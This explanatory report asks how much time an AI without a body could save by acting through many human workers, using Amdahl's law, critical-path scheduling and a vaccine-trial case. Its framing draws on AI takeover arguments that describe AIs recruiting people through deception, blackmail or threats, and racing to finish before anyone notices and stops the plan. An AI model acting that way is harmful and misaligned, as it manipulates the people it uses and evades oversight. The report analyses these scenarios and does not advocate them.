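# Can an AI that acts through people save time by using many of them at once?

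## A fast thinker that has to act through slow people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write, calculate and plan far faster than people do, but most of them have no body. When a task requires driving to a site, signing a lease or looking inside a locked cupboard, an AI without a robot has to get a person to do it, and that step goes only as fast as the person does. For example, an AI can draw up a building schedule in four minutes, but the builders will still need the summer to do the work.

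An AI that acts through people can save time by using many of them at once, but how much it saves depends heavily on the work. A hundred people can knock on a hundred doors in about the time one person takes to knock on one. Extra people save no time when each step depends on the result of the last, or when a single office handles the paperwork at its own speed. A large group also needs more instruction and checking than one trusted helper does.

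A *human intermediary* is someone who carries out a step that the AI cannot or does not carry out itself, whether or not they know who they work for. Examples include a courier who knows that a program booked the trip and a notary who believes the client is a small firm in another city.

### How large the difference in speed could be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running at 10,000 times the speed of the original. In the passage, which Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, such a mind reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Events outside seem to it to happen in slow motion, so that a teacup falling from a friend's hand takes several hours to reach the carpet. (That is a little generous.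 A cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which comes to an hour and a quarter at that speed.)

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on forms of superintelligence, Bostrom's fast mind could cope with the slow world by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Neither helps when it has to repair something the size of a car.

Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, gives a lower figure than Bostrom. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he defines "powerful AI" as a system that, among other things, takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, might hold it back. If a person takes a day to answer a question, an AI running at 100 times human speed could meanwhile do as much thinking as a person does in 100 days, compared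 with 27 years at Bostrom's speed.

While the AI waits for a person to act, it can work on something else or run no computation at all. The delay still uses up calendar time, which matters when there is a deadline or a competitor, or when somebody might notice the plan and stop it.

Faster thinking does little to reduce this kind of delay. Suppose a project needs ten days of desk work followed by ten days of site visits. An AI that works 100 times as fast as a person finishes the desk work in under two and a half hours, which cuts the project from twenty days to a little over ten. If the AI were a million times faster still, the project would still take ten days. This is an example of a general rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Once thinking takes almost no time, almost all the time left to save is in the site visits, so the AI has to look for savings among the people who make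 them.

### Whether people would do the work

All this assumes that an AI could get people to act for it. Much of the writing on this question comes from a debate about whether AI systems could seize power, where the lack of a body looks like a serious handicap.

Holden Karnofsky answered that objection in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by arguing that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies through deception, threats, or honest promises of better treatment later. The allies would then rent servers and hold property under their own names. On his assumptions, the computing power that trains the first human-level system could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, but the people they recruit can't be copied this way.

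In a more recent version of the argument, the AI may need fewer helpers. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask, and compares this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It cites a case in which a language model unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. But it also suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. If so, a crowd would be irrelevant, and the plan would take as long as those two assistants and their experiments took.

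Amodei observes that people already do a great deal for others they have never met in person. For example, a plumber who comes after a letting agent texts has usually met neither the agent nor the landlord. In a footnote, Amodei adds that AIs could manipulate or pay large numbers of people to do what the AIs want in the physical world.

Some of this paying has begun. RentAHuman, an online marketplace, advertises that AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own) can hire people there, and claims to have more than 787,000 profiles. Demand from AI agents looks much smaller. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected the public listings returned by searches of the site and one small rival on 31 May 2026, and found 779 that advertised a real task. Of these, 378 required someone to act in the physical world. Only 72 of the 779 came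 from accounts labelled as an agent or a bot, and those 72 appeared under just 20 names. The labels are weak evidence, since users or the platforms supply them. The public listings also contain no record of the work being done, so we can't tell from them how long anyone took.

For this report, it is enough that the channel exists. Critics of the takeover scenarios object instead that they skip the practical delays of managing people and of building and testing things. Karnofsky's argument does not really answer this objection, because an AI could recruit ten thousand willing helpers and still wait most of a year for them.

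### Latency and throughput

A group of workers can be fast in two senses. *Latency* is the time between asking for one thing and getting it. *Throughput* is the amount of work finished per day. A bakery that adds bakers and ovens makes more loaves each morning, but each loaf still takes as long to bake.

*Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the task of finding one fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten ordinary people searching at the same time would find it only a bit sooner than one, because their search times vary and one of them will probably get lucky. If there were ten facts to find, the ten people would do about as well as the single fast one.

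An AI that uses human intermediaries is mostly limited to the weaker of these options. More computing power may speed up its thinking. The AI can pay for a taxi or overtime, but it cannot make a person walk ten times as fast. To get much more done in the physical world, it has to add people.

How much adding people helps depends on what the AI is waiting for. Suppose it wants photographs of 50 shopfronts, and each takes one person an hour, travel included. One photographer would deliver the last picture after 50 hours, while 50 photographers working at once would deliver all of them after one hour. The extra people cut the latency too, at least for the shops at the end of the list, because most of the wait for those pictures was time in a queue. A fifty-first photographer would change nothing, because the remaining hour is the time the job itself takes.

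Now suppose that the AI needs one photograph before it can decide anything else. It waits an hour, whether it has one photographer or 50. If each picture reveals which shop to visit next, the 50 visits have to happen one after another and take 50 hours, with 49 photographers idle at any time. The number of visits, the length of each and the number of people are the same as before. The work takes longer only because the AI has to see each picture before it can send somebody to the next shop.

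### A thousand village pumps

Most real plans mix the two situations. For example, an AI might have to get 1,000 village water pumps inspected and repaired. It can write the schedule, the instructions and the permit application in minutes, so its thinking adds little time to the job. But it has no hands, so a person has to visit every pump.

Each pump needs one person-day (the work one person does in a day) of inspection and, later, one person-day of repair. Only one worker at a time works on each pump, so each visit takes at least a day. The repairs also need a permit, which the authorities will consider only once they have the inspection results. The AI can order parts only after it has the permit.

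| Step | Time | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit and brief the workers | 2 days | At once |
| Inspect 1,000 pumps | 1 person-day per pump | After the briefing |
| Obtain the permit | 30 days | When the inspection results are in |
| Order and receive the parts | 10 days | When the permit arrives |
| Repair 1,000 pumps | 1 person-day per pump | When the parts arrive |

It helps that nothing about the pumps is secret or sinister, because that leaves only the delays any honest employer would face. Karnofsky's allies would face similar delays. Ten people can view ten buildings on the same morning, but the lease on the chosen building still has to wait for the viewing and then for the landlord.

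In the pump plan, the AI is the *coordinator*, meaning whoever assigns the work, answers questions and combines the results. A human manager could fill the same role.

The inspections are *divisible work*, which can be split among people who do their parts at the same time. The permit is a *serial step*, which must wait for another step to finish or takes the same time however many people the coordinator assigns to it. The permit meets both conditions. The repairs meet only the first because they have to wait for the parts, but once the parts arrive, the repairs are as divisible as the inspections. The briefing meets only the second because it doesn't have to wait for another step and takes two days whether ten people attend or a thousand.

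*Speedup* is the time a plan takes with one worker divided by the time it takes with many, so a plan that shrinks from 100 days to 20 has a speedup of 5. The *serial share* is the fraction of the plan's one-worker duration that extra workers cannot shorten. It includes the 30 days for the permit but not the days of repair work, because more mechanics can finish the repairs sooner, even though the repairs come last.

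The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another, and the plan cannot take less time than that chain. In the pump plan, every step in the table waits for the one above it, so the whole table is the critical path. In a larger plan, several chains run side by side, and an AI that hires more people for a shorter chain will not finish the plan any earlier.

The table leaves out two problems, stragglers and coordination overhead. A *straggler* is the person or task that finishes last and holds up everything that depends on it. In the table, every inspection takes exactly one day, but in a real district some inspector would find the road flooded, and the permit application would sit unfinished until the last report came in. *Coordination overhead* is the time spent dividing, explaining, checking and joining work rather than doing it. In the table, a thousand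 workers are no harder to run than ten, but in practice someone has to assign the villages, explain what counts as a cracked valve and sort out the reports that contradict each other. The pump plan so far allows two days for this.

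## How undivided time limits the gain from more people

In the pump plan, extra workers shorten the inspections and the repairs, but the briefing, the permit and the parts order take as long as before. Amdahl's law limits the gain from extra workers in the same way that it limits what an AI can gain by thinking faster.

Let the time that one worker needs for the whole plan be 1. A fraction *s* of that time is the serial share. The remaining 1 − *s* is divisible work, and *n* workers who split it evenly finish it in (1 − *s*)/*n*. The whole plan then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*, so

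speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Adding workers shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the speedup approaches 1/*s* and never exceeds it. If a quarter of a plan is serial, a million workers cannot make it more than four times as fast.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although his three-page paper, Amdahl (1967), contains no equations. He was arguing against machines built from many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on managing data, and this work seemed to be unavoidably sequential. Amdahl thought the designers of a special-purpose machine might halve that 40% but would almost certainly not cut it by a factor of three. Halving it would limit the speedup to 5 times, and cutting it by a factor of three would raise the limit to 7.5 times. He put the limit at five to seven times the speed of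 a sequential machine, and concluded that work on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares the formula with the measured speed of teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had twenty small programming jobs, which the researchers assigned in advance so that the agents did not have to negotiate. In one version 18 of the jobs were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third 16 depended on one another. For five agents, the formula allows speedups of at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 for the three versions. As it predicts, the mostly independent jobs gained the most and the mostly dependent ones gained almost nothing. Even on the mostly independent jobs, the teams fell short of the maximum overall, though those using one of the three models, Claude Sonnet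 4.6, showed no significant shortfall. A test with five programs is weak evidence about a thousand mechanics, but the result suggests treating the formula as a best case rather than a forecast.

### The pump plan with more and more workers

One worker would spend 2 days on the briefing, 1,000 on the inspections and 1,000 on the repairs, and would wait 30 days for the permit and 10 for the parts. That makes 2,042 days, or more than five and a half years. With *n* workers the plan takes 42 + 2,000/*n* days.

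| Workers | Days | Speedup | Part of the schedule that is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,042 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 242 | 8.4 | 17% |
| 100 | 62 | 32.9 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 46.4 | 95% |

One worker would need 2,042 days, and 42 of those days, or about 2.1%, are for work that can't be divided. Adding nine workers saves 1,800 days, adding another 90 saves 180, and adding another 900 saves 18. The speedup stays below 49 however many workers are added, and a team of 48 reaches about half of that limit.

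The 42 days of serial work are only 2% of the schedule with one worker, but nearly all of it with 1,000, because adding workers shortens only the rest of the work.

The formula's result approaches 42 days as *n* grows, but the real plan can't take less than 44, because the inspections and the repairs each need at least a day, however many people do them. There are only 1,000 pumps, so any workers beyond the first 1,000 would have none to work on.

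An AI with 100 workers could save 18 days either by hiring 900 more people or by getting the permit in 12 days instead of 30. Amdahl's remark about wasted effort applies here too. Past the first hundred or so workers, an AI in a hurry should probably try to shorten the permit wait instead of recruiting more people.

Thinking faster does not shorten the 42 days. If the AI needs half an hour in total for the schedule, the instructions and the permit application, one that thinks 100 times as fast needs 18 seconds, so the project finishes less than half an hour sooner.

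Office work leaves more room for faster thinking. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same formula to office work but replaces the serial share with the share of work that must stay human. If a quarter of the work must stay human, AI can make the whole at most four times as fast.

### Plans with several branches

The pump plan is a single chain. To give it branches, suppose the AI also needs a storeroom, which takes 20 days to rent and must be ready before it can order the parts. Suppose too that the mechanics need eight days of training on a new valve, at any time between the briefing and the repairs. With a worker for every pump, the plan now contains three chains:

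- briefing (2 days), then inspections (1), permit (30), parts (10) and repairs (1): 44 days
- storeroom (20 days), then parts (10) and repairs (1): 31 days
- briefing (2 days), then training (8) and repairs (1): 11 days

The first chain is the longest, so it is the critical path, and the plan takes 44 days. The storeroom could be 13 days late, and the training 33 days late, without delaying the plan. If the AI paid three letting agents to find a storeroom in five days, the plan would still take 44 days.

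The critical path can also change. If the permit took 10 days instead of 30, the first chain would shrink to 24 days, but the plan would still take 31 because the storeroom chain would now be the longest. Cutting 20 days from the permit would therefore save only 13 days overall.

Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, turned this kind of reasoning into a method for large engineering projects. A planner works forwards through the chart to find the earliest time each step can start, then backwards from the finish to find the latest. The gap between the two is the step's float, and steps with no float are critical. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, recall that they first called the chain of critical steps the "main chain", and that the better name, "critical path", came from the developers of PERT, a similar method for the US Navy's Polaris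 missile programme.

Kelley and Walker's first real test was a $10 million chemical plant that du Pont was building. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and the company's ordinary schedulers had missed three of them. By their calculations, the builders could finish two months sooner at no extra cost, and another two months sooner for 1% more in direct costs. Nobody ran the project on this schedule, so those savings were only calculated. But managers at du Pont's Louisville works did use the method for maintenance shutdowns, and the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93. Kelley and Walker expected a further fall to 78 hours from speeding up the critical jobs.

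Before this, du Pont's managers had usually responded to a threatened delay by adding workers to every job at once, which Walker called "beating the project to death". If nine jobs in ten have slack, most of those extra workers do not shorten the project. An AI that can recruit thousands of people could make the same mistake on a larger scale, although it could easily calculate how much slack each job has.

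Computer scientists have a more compact way to describe a branching plan. Its *work* is the time that one worker would need for everything, and its *span* is the length of the critical path. A team of *n* cannot finish sooner than the span, or sooner than the work divided by *n*. In 1974, Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved a limit in the other direction. If every step takes one unit of time, *n* processors need at most

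span + (work − span)/*n*

The proof of Brent's formula starts with a schedule for as many workers as the plan could use. This schedule takes exactly the span, with some number of one-day jobs on each day. A team of 100 then works through the same days in order. A day with 250 jobs takes them three days, which is two and a half rounded up. Rounding up adds less than one day for each day of the original schedule, so it adds less than the span in total. Adding up the days gives Brent's formula.

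The original pump plan, without the storeroom and the training, has a work of 2,042 days and a span of 44, if each day of waiting counts as a one-day job. With 100 workers, it must take between 44 and 64 days, and it actually takes 62. Dividing the work by the span gives the largest possible speedup, 46.4. Amdahl's law gives a slightly higher figure, 48.6, because it treats the day that each visit needs as endlessly divisible, while the span includes that day in full. Leiserson, in *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*, complains that writers on parallel computing keep citing Amdahl when this theory is more general and precise. For the pumps, the two answers differ by about 5%. For a plan with dozens of branches, it is better to compute the span, because the serial share is hard even to define.

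The critical path is calculated as if every chain had enough workers. Kelley and Walker describe a schedule that needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available. Rearranging the jobs for eight mechanics lengthened the critical path by about 20%. Hiring therefore helps when a shortage of people is delaying the longest chain, but only until that chain takes no longer than its own steps require.

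Long chains also occur in work that an AI might do without human help. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of making a robot factory more productive. Engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, and no number of additional engineers will double the factory's output in ten minutes. Trammell makes the same point about experiments on AI systems, where more computing power allows more experiments at once but does not shorten any one of them. He thinks the limit could be eased, for example by an accurate simulator of the production line that would let the engineers test many changes in parallel.

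### Taking on a bigger job

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size while the number of workers grows. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that almost nobody uses a large computer that way. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations, with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs, but the team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

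They got these figures by making the problems bigger. When scientists get a more powerful computer, they tend to run a finer simulation in the same time rather than the same simulation faster. The divisible part grows with the number of processors, while loading the program and other serial steps take about as long as before. If *s′* is the fraction of the parallel run time taken up by serial steps, a single processor would need *s′* + (1 − *s′*)*n* times as long to solve the enlarged problem. Gustafson called this ratio the scaled speedup. It rises linearly with *n*, without limit.

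*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that the two formulas are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. In the pump plan, for example, the fixed 42 days are 2.1% of the schedule for one worker and 68% of the schedule for 100. Putting the first percentage into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 32.9, and so does putting the second into Gustafson's. Gustafson's real disagreement was with Amdahl's assumption about what people do with extra processors.

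Suppose the AI takes on 5,000 pumps. One worker would need 10,042 days, or about 27 years. With 5,000 workers the job takes 44 days, the same as 1,000 pumps with 1,000 workers. The serial share drops to 0.4% and the speedup rises to 228. Even with only 1,000 workers, the AI finishes in 52 days, so it gets 4,000 more pumps working in eight more days.

This helps an actor who wants as much done as possible, such as a water charity, but not one who must finish a fixed task before a rival reacts. If the rival will act on day 40, the AI will miss the deadline whether it has 1,000 workers or 100,000. Reducing the task, the reverse of Gustafson's argument, would not help either, because a single pump with a single worker needs the same briefing, permit and parts, and also takes 44 days.

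Gustafson's reply also depends on the serial steps staying the same length as the job grows. He found that this was roughly true of his simulations. It is less clearly true of a permit office, which might take longer to process 5,000 pumps than 1,000. If the permit took five times as long, the larger job would need at least 164 days, and the speedup could not exceed 62.

Decisions that only one person can make cause a similar problem. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models work shared between people and AI, in which some fraction of the decisions is new to the AI and needs human judgement. Liang treats that fraction as the serial part in Amdahl's law. In the model, human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stays constant, with no intermediate case. Suppose that one pump in a hundred has a fault that only the district engineer can assess, and that each assessment takes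 a day. A thousand pumps then add 10 days of waiting for the engineer and 5,000 add 50, however many mechanics are available. Liang's model is deliberately simple and doesn't estimate how common such decisions are, but it shows why, before relying on Gustafson, a planner should check whether they increase with the size of the task.

### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's formula assumes that coordination takes no time. So does Brent's, and Brent says explicitly that he ignores the time processors spend communicating and fetching data. But Amdahl himself estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver only 1.8 times the performance, partly because they would interfere with each other.

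The formula also puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Kelley and Walker warned that a job might seem to need ten men when there was only enough working space for five. Tools can also run short. *People evaluate idle collaborators based on their impact on task*, a study in the journal *Cognition*, varied the size of a group, the amount of work and the number of tools, and asked participants how acceptable it was for one member to do nothing. Participants found idleness more acceptable when that member's help would have made less difference to the finishing time. A version of Amdahl's law that included all three factors matched their judgements better than simpler rules did. The study measured opinions about idleness, not how fast groups work, but it suggests people already allow for bottlenecks that the basic formula omits.

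These omissions all make the formula overestimate the time saved. But the formula can also underestimate it, because it assumes the sequence of steps is fixed. For instance, if the AI could order the parts while the permit was still pending, it would save up to ten days without hiring anyone.

Finally, the formula assumes that all workers work at the same speed. If 999 of the 1,000 inspectors report after one day and the last takes five, the average inspection still takes about one day, but the project takes 48 days instead of 44.

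## Steps that more people cannot shorten, and plans that can be rearranged

Hiring more people does not shorten the 42 fixed days of the pump plan, but other measures might. Those days are made up of three waits with different causes. The briefing takes two days because people need time to learn, the permit takes 30 because an office has to approve it, and the parts take ten because a factory has to make them and a lorry has to deliver them. An AI needs to know the cause of each wait before trying to shorten it, because it can pay for a faster lorry, but paying an official for a faster permit is usually a crime.

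### Physical processes and permissions

Some steps take as long as a physical or biological process takes, such as concrete setting or a body responding to a vaccine. *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020), an article by two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that early antibodies peak within about four weeks of vaccination, and that side effects that a vaccine might plausibly have caused generally begin within six. A clinic with a thousand nurses can observe more patients at once than a clinic with one nurse, but it has to wait the same six weeks. Similarly, a large crew can pour a thousand concrete bases in one day, but each base takes as long to harden as a single one would, unless the crew uses a faster-setting cement.

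A step can also wait for the consent of one office or one person. In the United States, companies that plan certain large mergers must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and another government agency, then wait. According to the FTC, the standard wait is 30 days, or 15 for a bankruptcy or a cash offer made directly to shareholders. Under the U.S. Code (2017), the wait normally starts when the completed forms from both companies arrive. A company with 500 lawyers may file sooner than a company with five, but it then waits the same 30 days.

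If the reviewing agency wants to know more, it sends both companies a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must substantially comply, and then the agency typically has another 30 days to review the deal before they can close it. The 500 lawyers are useful here because they can divide up the search of the companies' files. But even if they finished overnight, the deal would still take about 60 days if the agency used both 30-day periods in full.

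Unlike concrete, an official can decide to go faster. The agencies may end the merger wait early, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists deals for which they did. An AI that wants a permit sooner should therefore work on the application, either by answering likely questions in advance or by proposing something that raises fewer of them. Neither requires many people. An official who becomes suspicious can also slow the process by asking for more documents.

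### Trust and training

Some people will act only for someone they trust, and trust takes time. The closest thing to a measurement of that time comes from friendship research by Jeffrey Hall, a professor of communication studies, described in the University of Kansas' *How to make friends* (2018). Hall asked 355 adults who had recently moved home about one person they had met since. He then surveyed 112 first-year students several times during their first months at university. From the two studies, he estimated people need 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends and more than 200 to become good friends. Hours spent working together counted for less.

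Some of the students spent a third of their waking hours in a month with one good friend, or a little over five hours a day. Even at that pace, 200 hours take more than five weeks. If ten charming strangers each spend 20 hours with a landowner, that does not make any of them a good friend.

Hall's figures are a rough guide at best. People who like each other choose to spend more time together, so some of the hours are probably a result of the friendship rather than a cause of it. Most jobs also require much less than friendship. For a courier, a payment and a tracking number are enough. And an AI that can hold a thousand conversations at once could get to know a thousand people in the time it takes to get to know one. But Hall's participants were making friends with other people, so hours with an AI may not count in the same way.

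Training, like trust, requires each person to put in the time. A thousand mechanics can take an eight-day course together, but they can't shorten it by dividing the lessons among themselves. An AI can often avoid the wait by hiring people who already have the skill. It can also schedule the course during another delay, as the branched version of the pump plan does with the valve training.

### Joining and testing the parts

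Many teams can work on the parts of a product separately, but someone still has to put the parts together and test the result. One team can design an aircraft's engine while another designs its wings, but a test flight needs both, and if it reveals a fault, one of the teams has to revise its design. Each revision adds another step that can't start until the one before it is finished.

People who doubt that an AI could quickly arm itself against humanity often point to how long large engineering projects take. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from the first designs to production at scale. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. A new computer chip takes years to go from design to manufacture, in plants that cost billions of dollars. These projects already had thousands of workers and enormous budgets, so a shortage of workers probably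 wasn't the main reason they took so long.

However, these projects may not have needed the ten or fifteen years they took. Governments argue about money and change their minds about what they want, and in peacetime they have little reason to accept a worse aircraft in order to get it sooner. An actor with a single aim and no disputes over funding might be much faster. Still, the examples are evidence against the idea that an AI could finish such a project in a few weeks by recruiting helpers online.

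Software has better data, because its managers have spent decades trying to predict how long projects take. According to a 2019 post in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, adding people can shorten a project, but cannot bring it below 75% of its *nominal* schedule, the duration that a cost model gives as the most efficient. The post traces this well-known limit to the early work of the software engineer Barry Boehm, and recommends it as a replacement for Brooks's law, the older warning that adding people to a late project makes it later.

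Even this limited saving takes much more effort. Boehm helped to develop COCOMO II, a cost model that his group fitted to 161 industrial projects. Yang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort* that finishing in 75% of the nominal time takes 43% more effort in this model. An earlier version had put the increase at 23%. On the newer figure, a job that ten people could do in a year would need 19 people to finish in nine months. SLIM, a competing model, implies that the same saving would roughly triple the effort.

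In Boehm's original model, larger programs also take longer even with the most efficient staffing. A program that needs ten times the work has a nominal schedule a little over twice as long. The village pumps are different because no pump has to fit together with any other.

The 75% limit is less firm than the magazine post suggests. Yang and colleagues looked at 99 projects whose staff had reported a normal schedule, and found that 19 had finished in less than 77% of the time the model estimated. They think that people often don't realise how compressed their schedules are. The model may also have overestimated how long some of those projects needed, in which case their schedules weren't compressed at all. Either way, projects get close to the supposed limit without their staff noticing. Some of the agreement among cost models also comes from how their designers built them. SLIM has an "impossible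 region" for short schedules, and another model, SEER-SEM, rules out anything below its minimum time.

COCOMO II covers schedule compression only up to 25%. *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort in COCOMO II Model* proposes an extension for projects that have to go further, which suggests that some can. It therefore seems safer to treat 75% of the normal schedule as the point where extra programmers become a very expensive way to save time than as an absolute limit. All these projects also made software in roughly the usual way, and a different way of working might have a different limit.

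### Changing the order of the steps

Many serial steps are serial only because of how the work was planned. In the pump plan, the AI orders the parts only after the permit arrives, though nothing physical requires this. Once the inspections are finished, the AI knows which parts it needs and can order them on the day it applies for the permit. The parts then arrive 20 days before the permit does, and the fixed time falls from 42 days to 32. The largest possible speedup under Amdahl's law rises from just under 49 to 63.5.

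Saving the ten days carries a financial risk, because if the authorities refuse the permit, the AI is left with valves it doesn't need. With a 5% chance of refusal and no refunds, the expected loss is 5% of the parts bill, which may be worth paying to save ten days. The risk may not be worth taking for something more expensive and harder to resell.

The AI could also split the 1,000 pumps into batches. With 100 workers, the inspections take ten days, and in the original plan the first 100 reports wait until the last 100 are ready. Suppose the permit office accepts a separate application each day and takes 30 days to process each one, however many are pending. The first permits then arrive on day 33, and the mechanics can start the next morning while the office considers the rest.

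| Plan | 100 workers | 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 days | 44 days |
| Parts ordered while the permit is pending | 52 days | 34 days |
| Separate application each day as well | 43 days | 34 days |

With both changes, 100 workers finish a day sooner than 1,000 workers do under the original plan. Separate applications save the larger group no time, because it inspects every pump on the same day anyway. The table assumes that the permit office handles ten applications as quickly as one, though it might well be slower. Still, an AI that can test thousands of schedules in a minute is well suited to finding changes like these, and they cost far less than hiring another 900 mechanics.

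American shipyards made a similar change during the Second World War. In the older method, workers built a ship piece by piece on the slipway, the ramp that leads down to the water, where only so many people can work at once. For the Liberty ships, a class of standard cargo vessels, crews built many large sections at the same time elsewhere in the yard, and cranes then lifted the sections on to the slipway for welding. Building times fell from months to weeks, partly because of prefabrication and partly because the yards built the same design repeatedly and their workers got better at it. Counting the days from when the keel was laid also slightly overstates the time saved by prefabrication, because it leaves out the work on any sections finished beforehand.

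Workers still had to join the prefabricated sections on the slipway, and the sections fitted only because the designers had settled the shape of every edge in advance. That was practical for a standard ship, but it is much harder for a product that nobody has built before, because its designers often discover a mismatch between two parts only when they try to join them.

### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial

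In 2020, the drug companies Pfizer and BioNTech tested a Covid-19 vaccine. They had plenty of money, tens of thousands of volunteers and strong reasons to hurry, so the waits that remained were probably ones that people and money could not remove.

The companies saved some time by overlapping stages. Developers usually test a vaccine in three phases, starting with a small group to check safety and dosage and ending with thousands of people to see whether it works. They often stop between phases to study the results and set up the next trial. According to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*, a single study covering all three phases began on 29 April. On 27 July, BioNTech (July 2020) announced that the companies had chosen the final candidate and started a combined second and third phase, with up to 30,000 participants.

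Another part of the trial went faster because there were more volunteers. Half of them received the vaccine and half a placebo, and the researchers then had to wait until enough people fell ill to compare the two groups. The plan set the final analysis at 164 confirmed cases (Pfizer and BioNTech, 2020). This waiting can be divided among more people, so if infections are equally common throughout, twice as many volunteers produce 164 cases in half the time. The final analysis had 170 cases, so a trial a tenth of the size would have had about 17 by then.

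The trial grew from the 120 sites originally planned to 152, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*. Pfizer (September 2020) proposed raising the number of participants to about 44,000, mainly to include a wider range of people, though a larger trial also collects cases faster. The FDA noted that infections in the United States had increased since late October. That increase, which no planner could have arranged, must also have brought the analysis forward.

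BioNTech (November 2020) announced the first result on 9 November. Based on 94 cases, the vaccine appeared to be more than 90% effective. But the companies could not yet ask for emergency authorization, because the FDA also required safety data. At least half of the vaccinated volunteers had to be observed for two months after their second dose, which came 21 days after the first. From then on, the application date depended on the safety data, and another 10,000 volunteers would not have made it earlier.

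Instant recruitment could have saved about a month of this sixteen-week wait. The gap between the doses and the two months of watching took up the other twelve weeks. If all the volunteers had had their first injection on the first day, 27 July, they would have had the second on 17 August and completed the two months on 17 October. The trial could not have met the FDA's condition before then. Pfizer (November 2020) announced on 18 November that it had met the condition, and filed the application two days later.

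Volunteers who join late can even make a median follow-up time harder to reach, because they lower it. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reported a two-month median for a subset of about 19,000 people in each group. A trial of that size had a more than 83% chance of detecting at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. More volunteers would have raised the chance of detecting rare side effects, but would not have helped with one that takes six weeks to appear, because observing 44,000 people for a week provides no evidence about what happens in the sixth week.

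The wait was partly a biological process, but its exact length of two months was a regulatory choice. The FDA recommended that period in its guidance, and Krause and Gruber defend it by noting that side effects usually begin within six weeks and that any quick loss of protection might start to show in the second month. The World Health Organization had proposed three months for its own emergency listing, and the FDA generally requires at least six before it grants a full licence. A regulator could have shortened the wait by accepting more risk, though Krause and Gruber warned that this could destroy the decision's scientific credibility.

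### Learning in rounds

Trial and error seems the hardest kind of work to divide, because each attempt depends on the result of the last. Suppose a leaking pump can be sealed in two ways, the AI doesn't know which is better, and it takes 30 days to see whether a seal has held. If the AI repairs 1,000 pumps one at a time, choosing each seal based on all the earlier results, the work takes 30,000 days, or about 82 years. If it repairs them all at once, it finds out which method is better after 30 days, when there are no pumps left to repair.

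The AI could instead work in a few rounds, with many repairs in each. Mathematicians call this a batched bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose odds the player must learn by playing. A player chooses among *K* options for a total of *T* trials and sees the results only at the end of each round. The player's *regret* is the total reward lost, on average, compared with choosing the best option every time. For the pumps, it is the number of extra leaks from using the worse seal.

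Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, worked out how much a limited number of rounds costs. With *M* rounds, fixed in advance, the smallest regret that a player can guarantee whatever the odds turn out to be grows roughly as

√*K* × *T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − *M*)))

With one round, the exponent is 1, so the losses grow in proportion to the number of trials. With more rounds, the exponent falls quickly towards 1/2, the best a player can guarantee by learning from every trial. The third column below gives the part of the formula that depends on *T*, for 1,000 pumps.

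| Rounds | Exponent | Regret term for 1,000 pumps | Time at 30 days a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 30 days |
| 2 | 2/3 | 100 | 60 days |
| 3 | 4/7 | 52 | 90 days |
| 4 | 8/15 | 40 | 120 days |
| 5 | 16/31 | 35 | 150 days |
| 1,000 | about 1/2 | 32 | 82 years |

The formula leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, so the third column is useful for comparing the rows but not for predicting the number of leaks. Still, four rounds, which take four months, get most of the benefit of learning one pump at a time.

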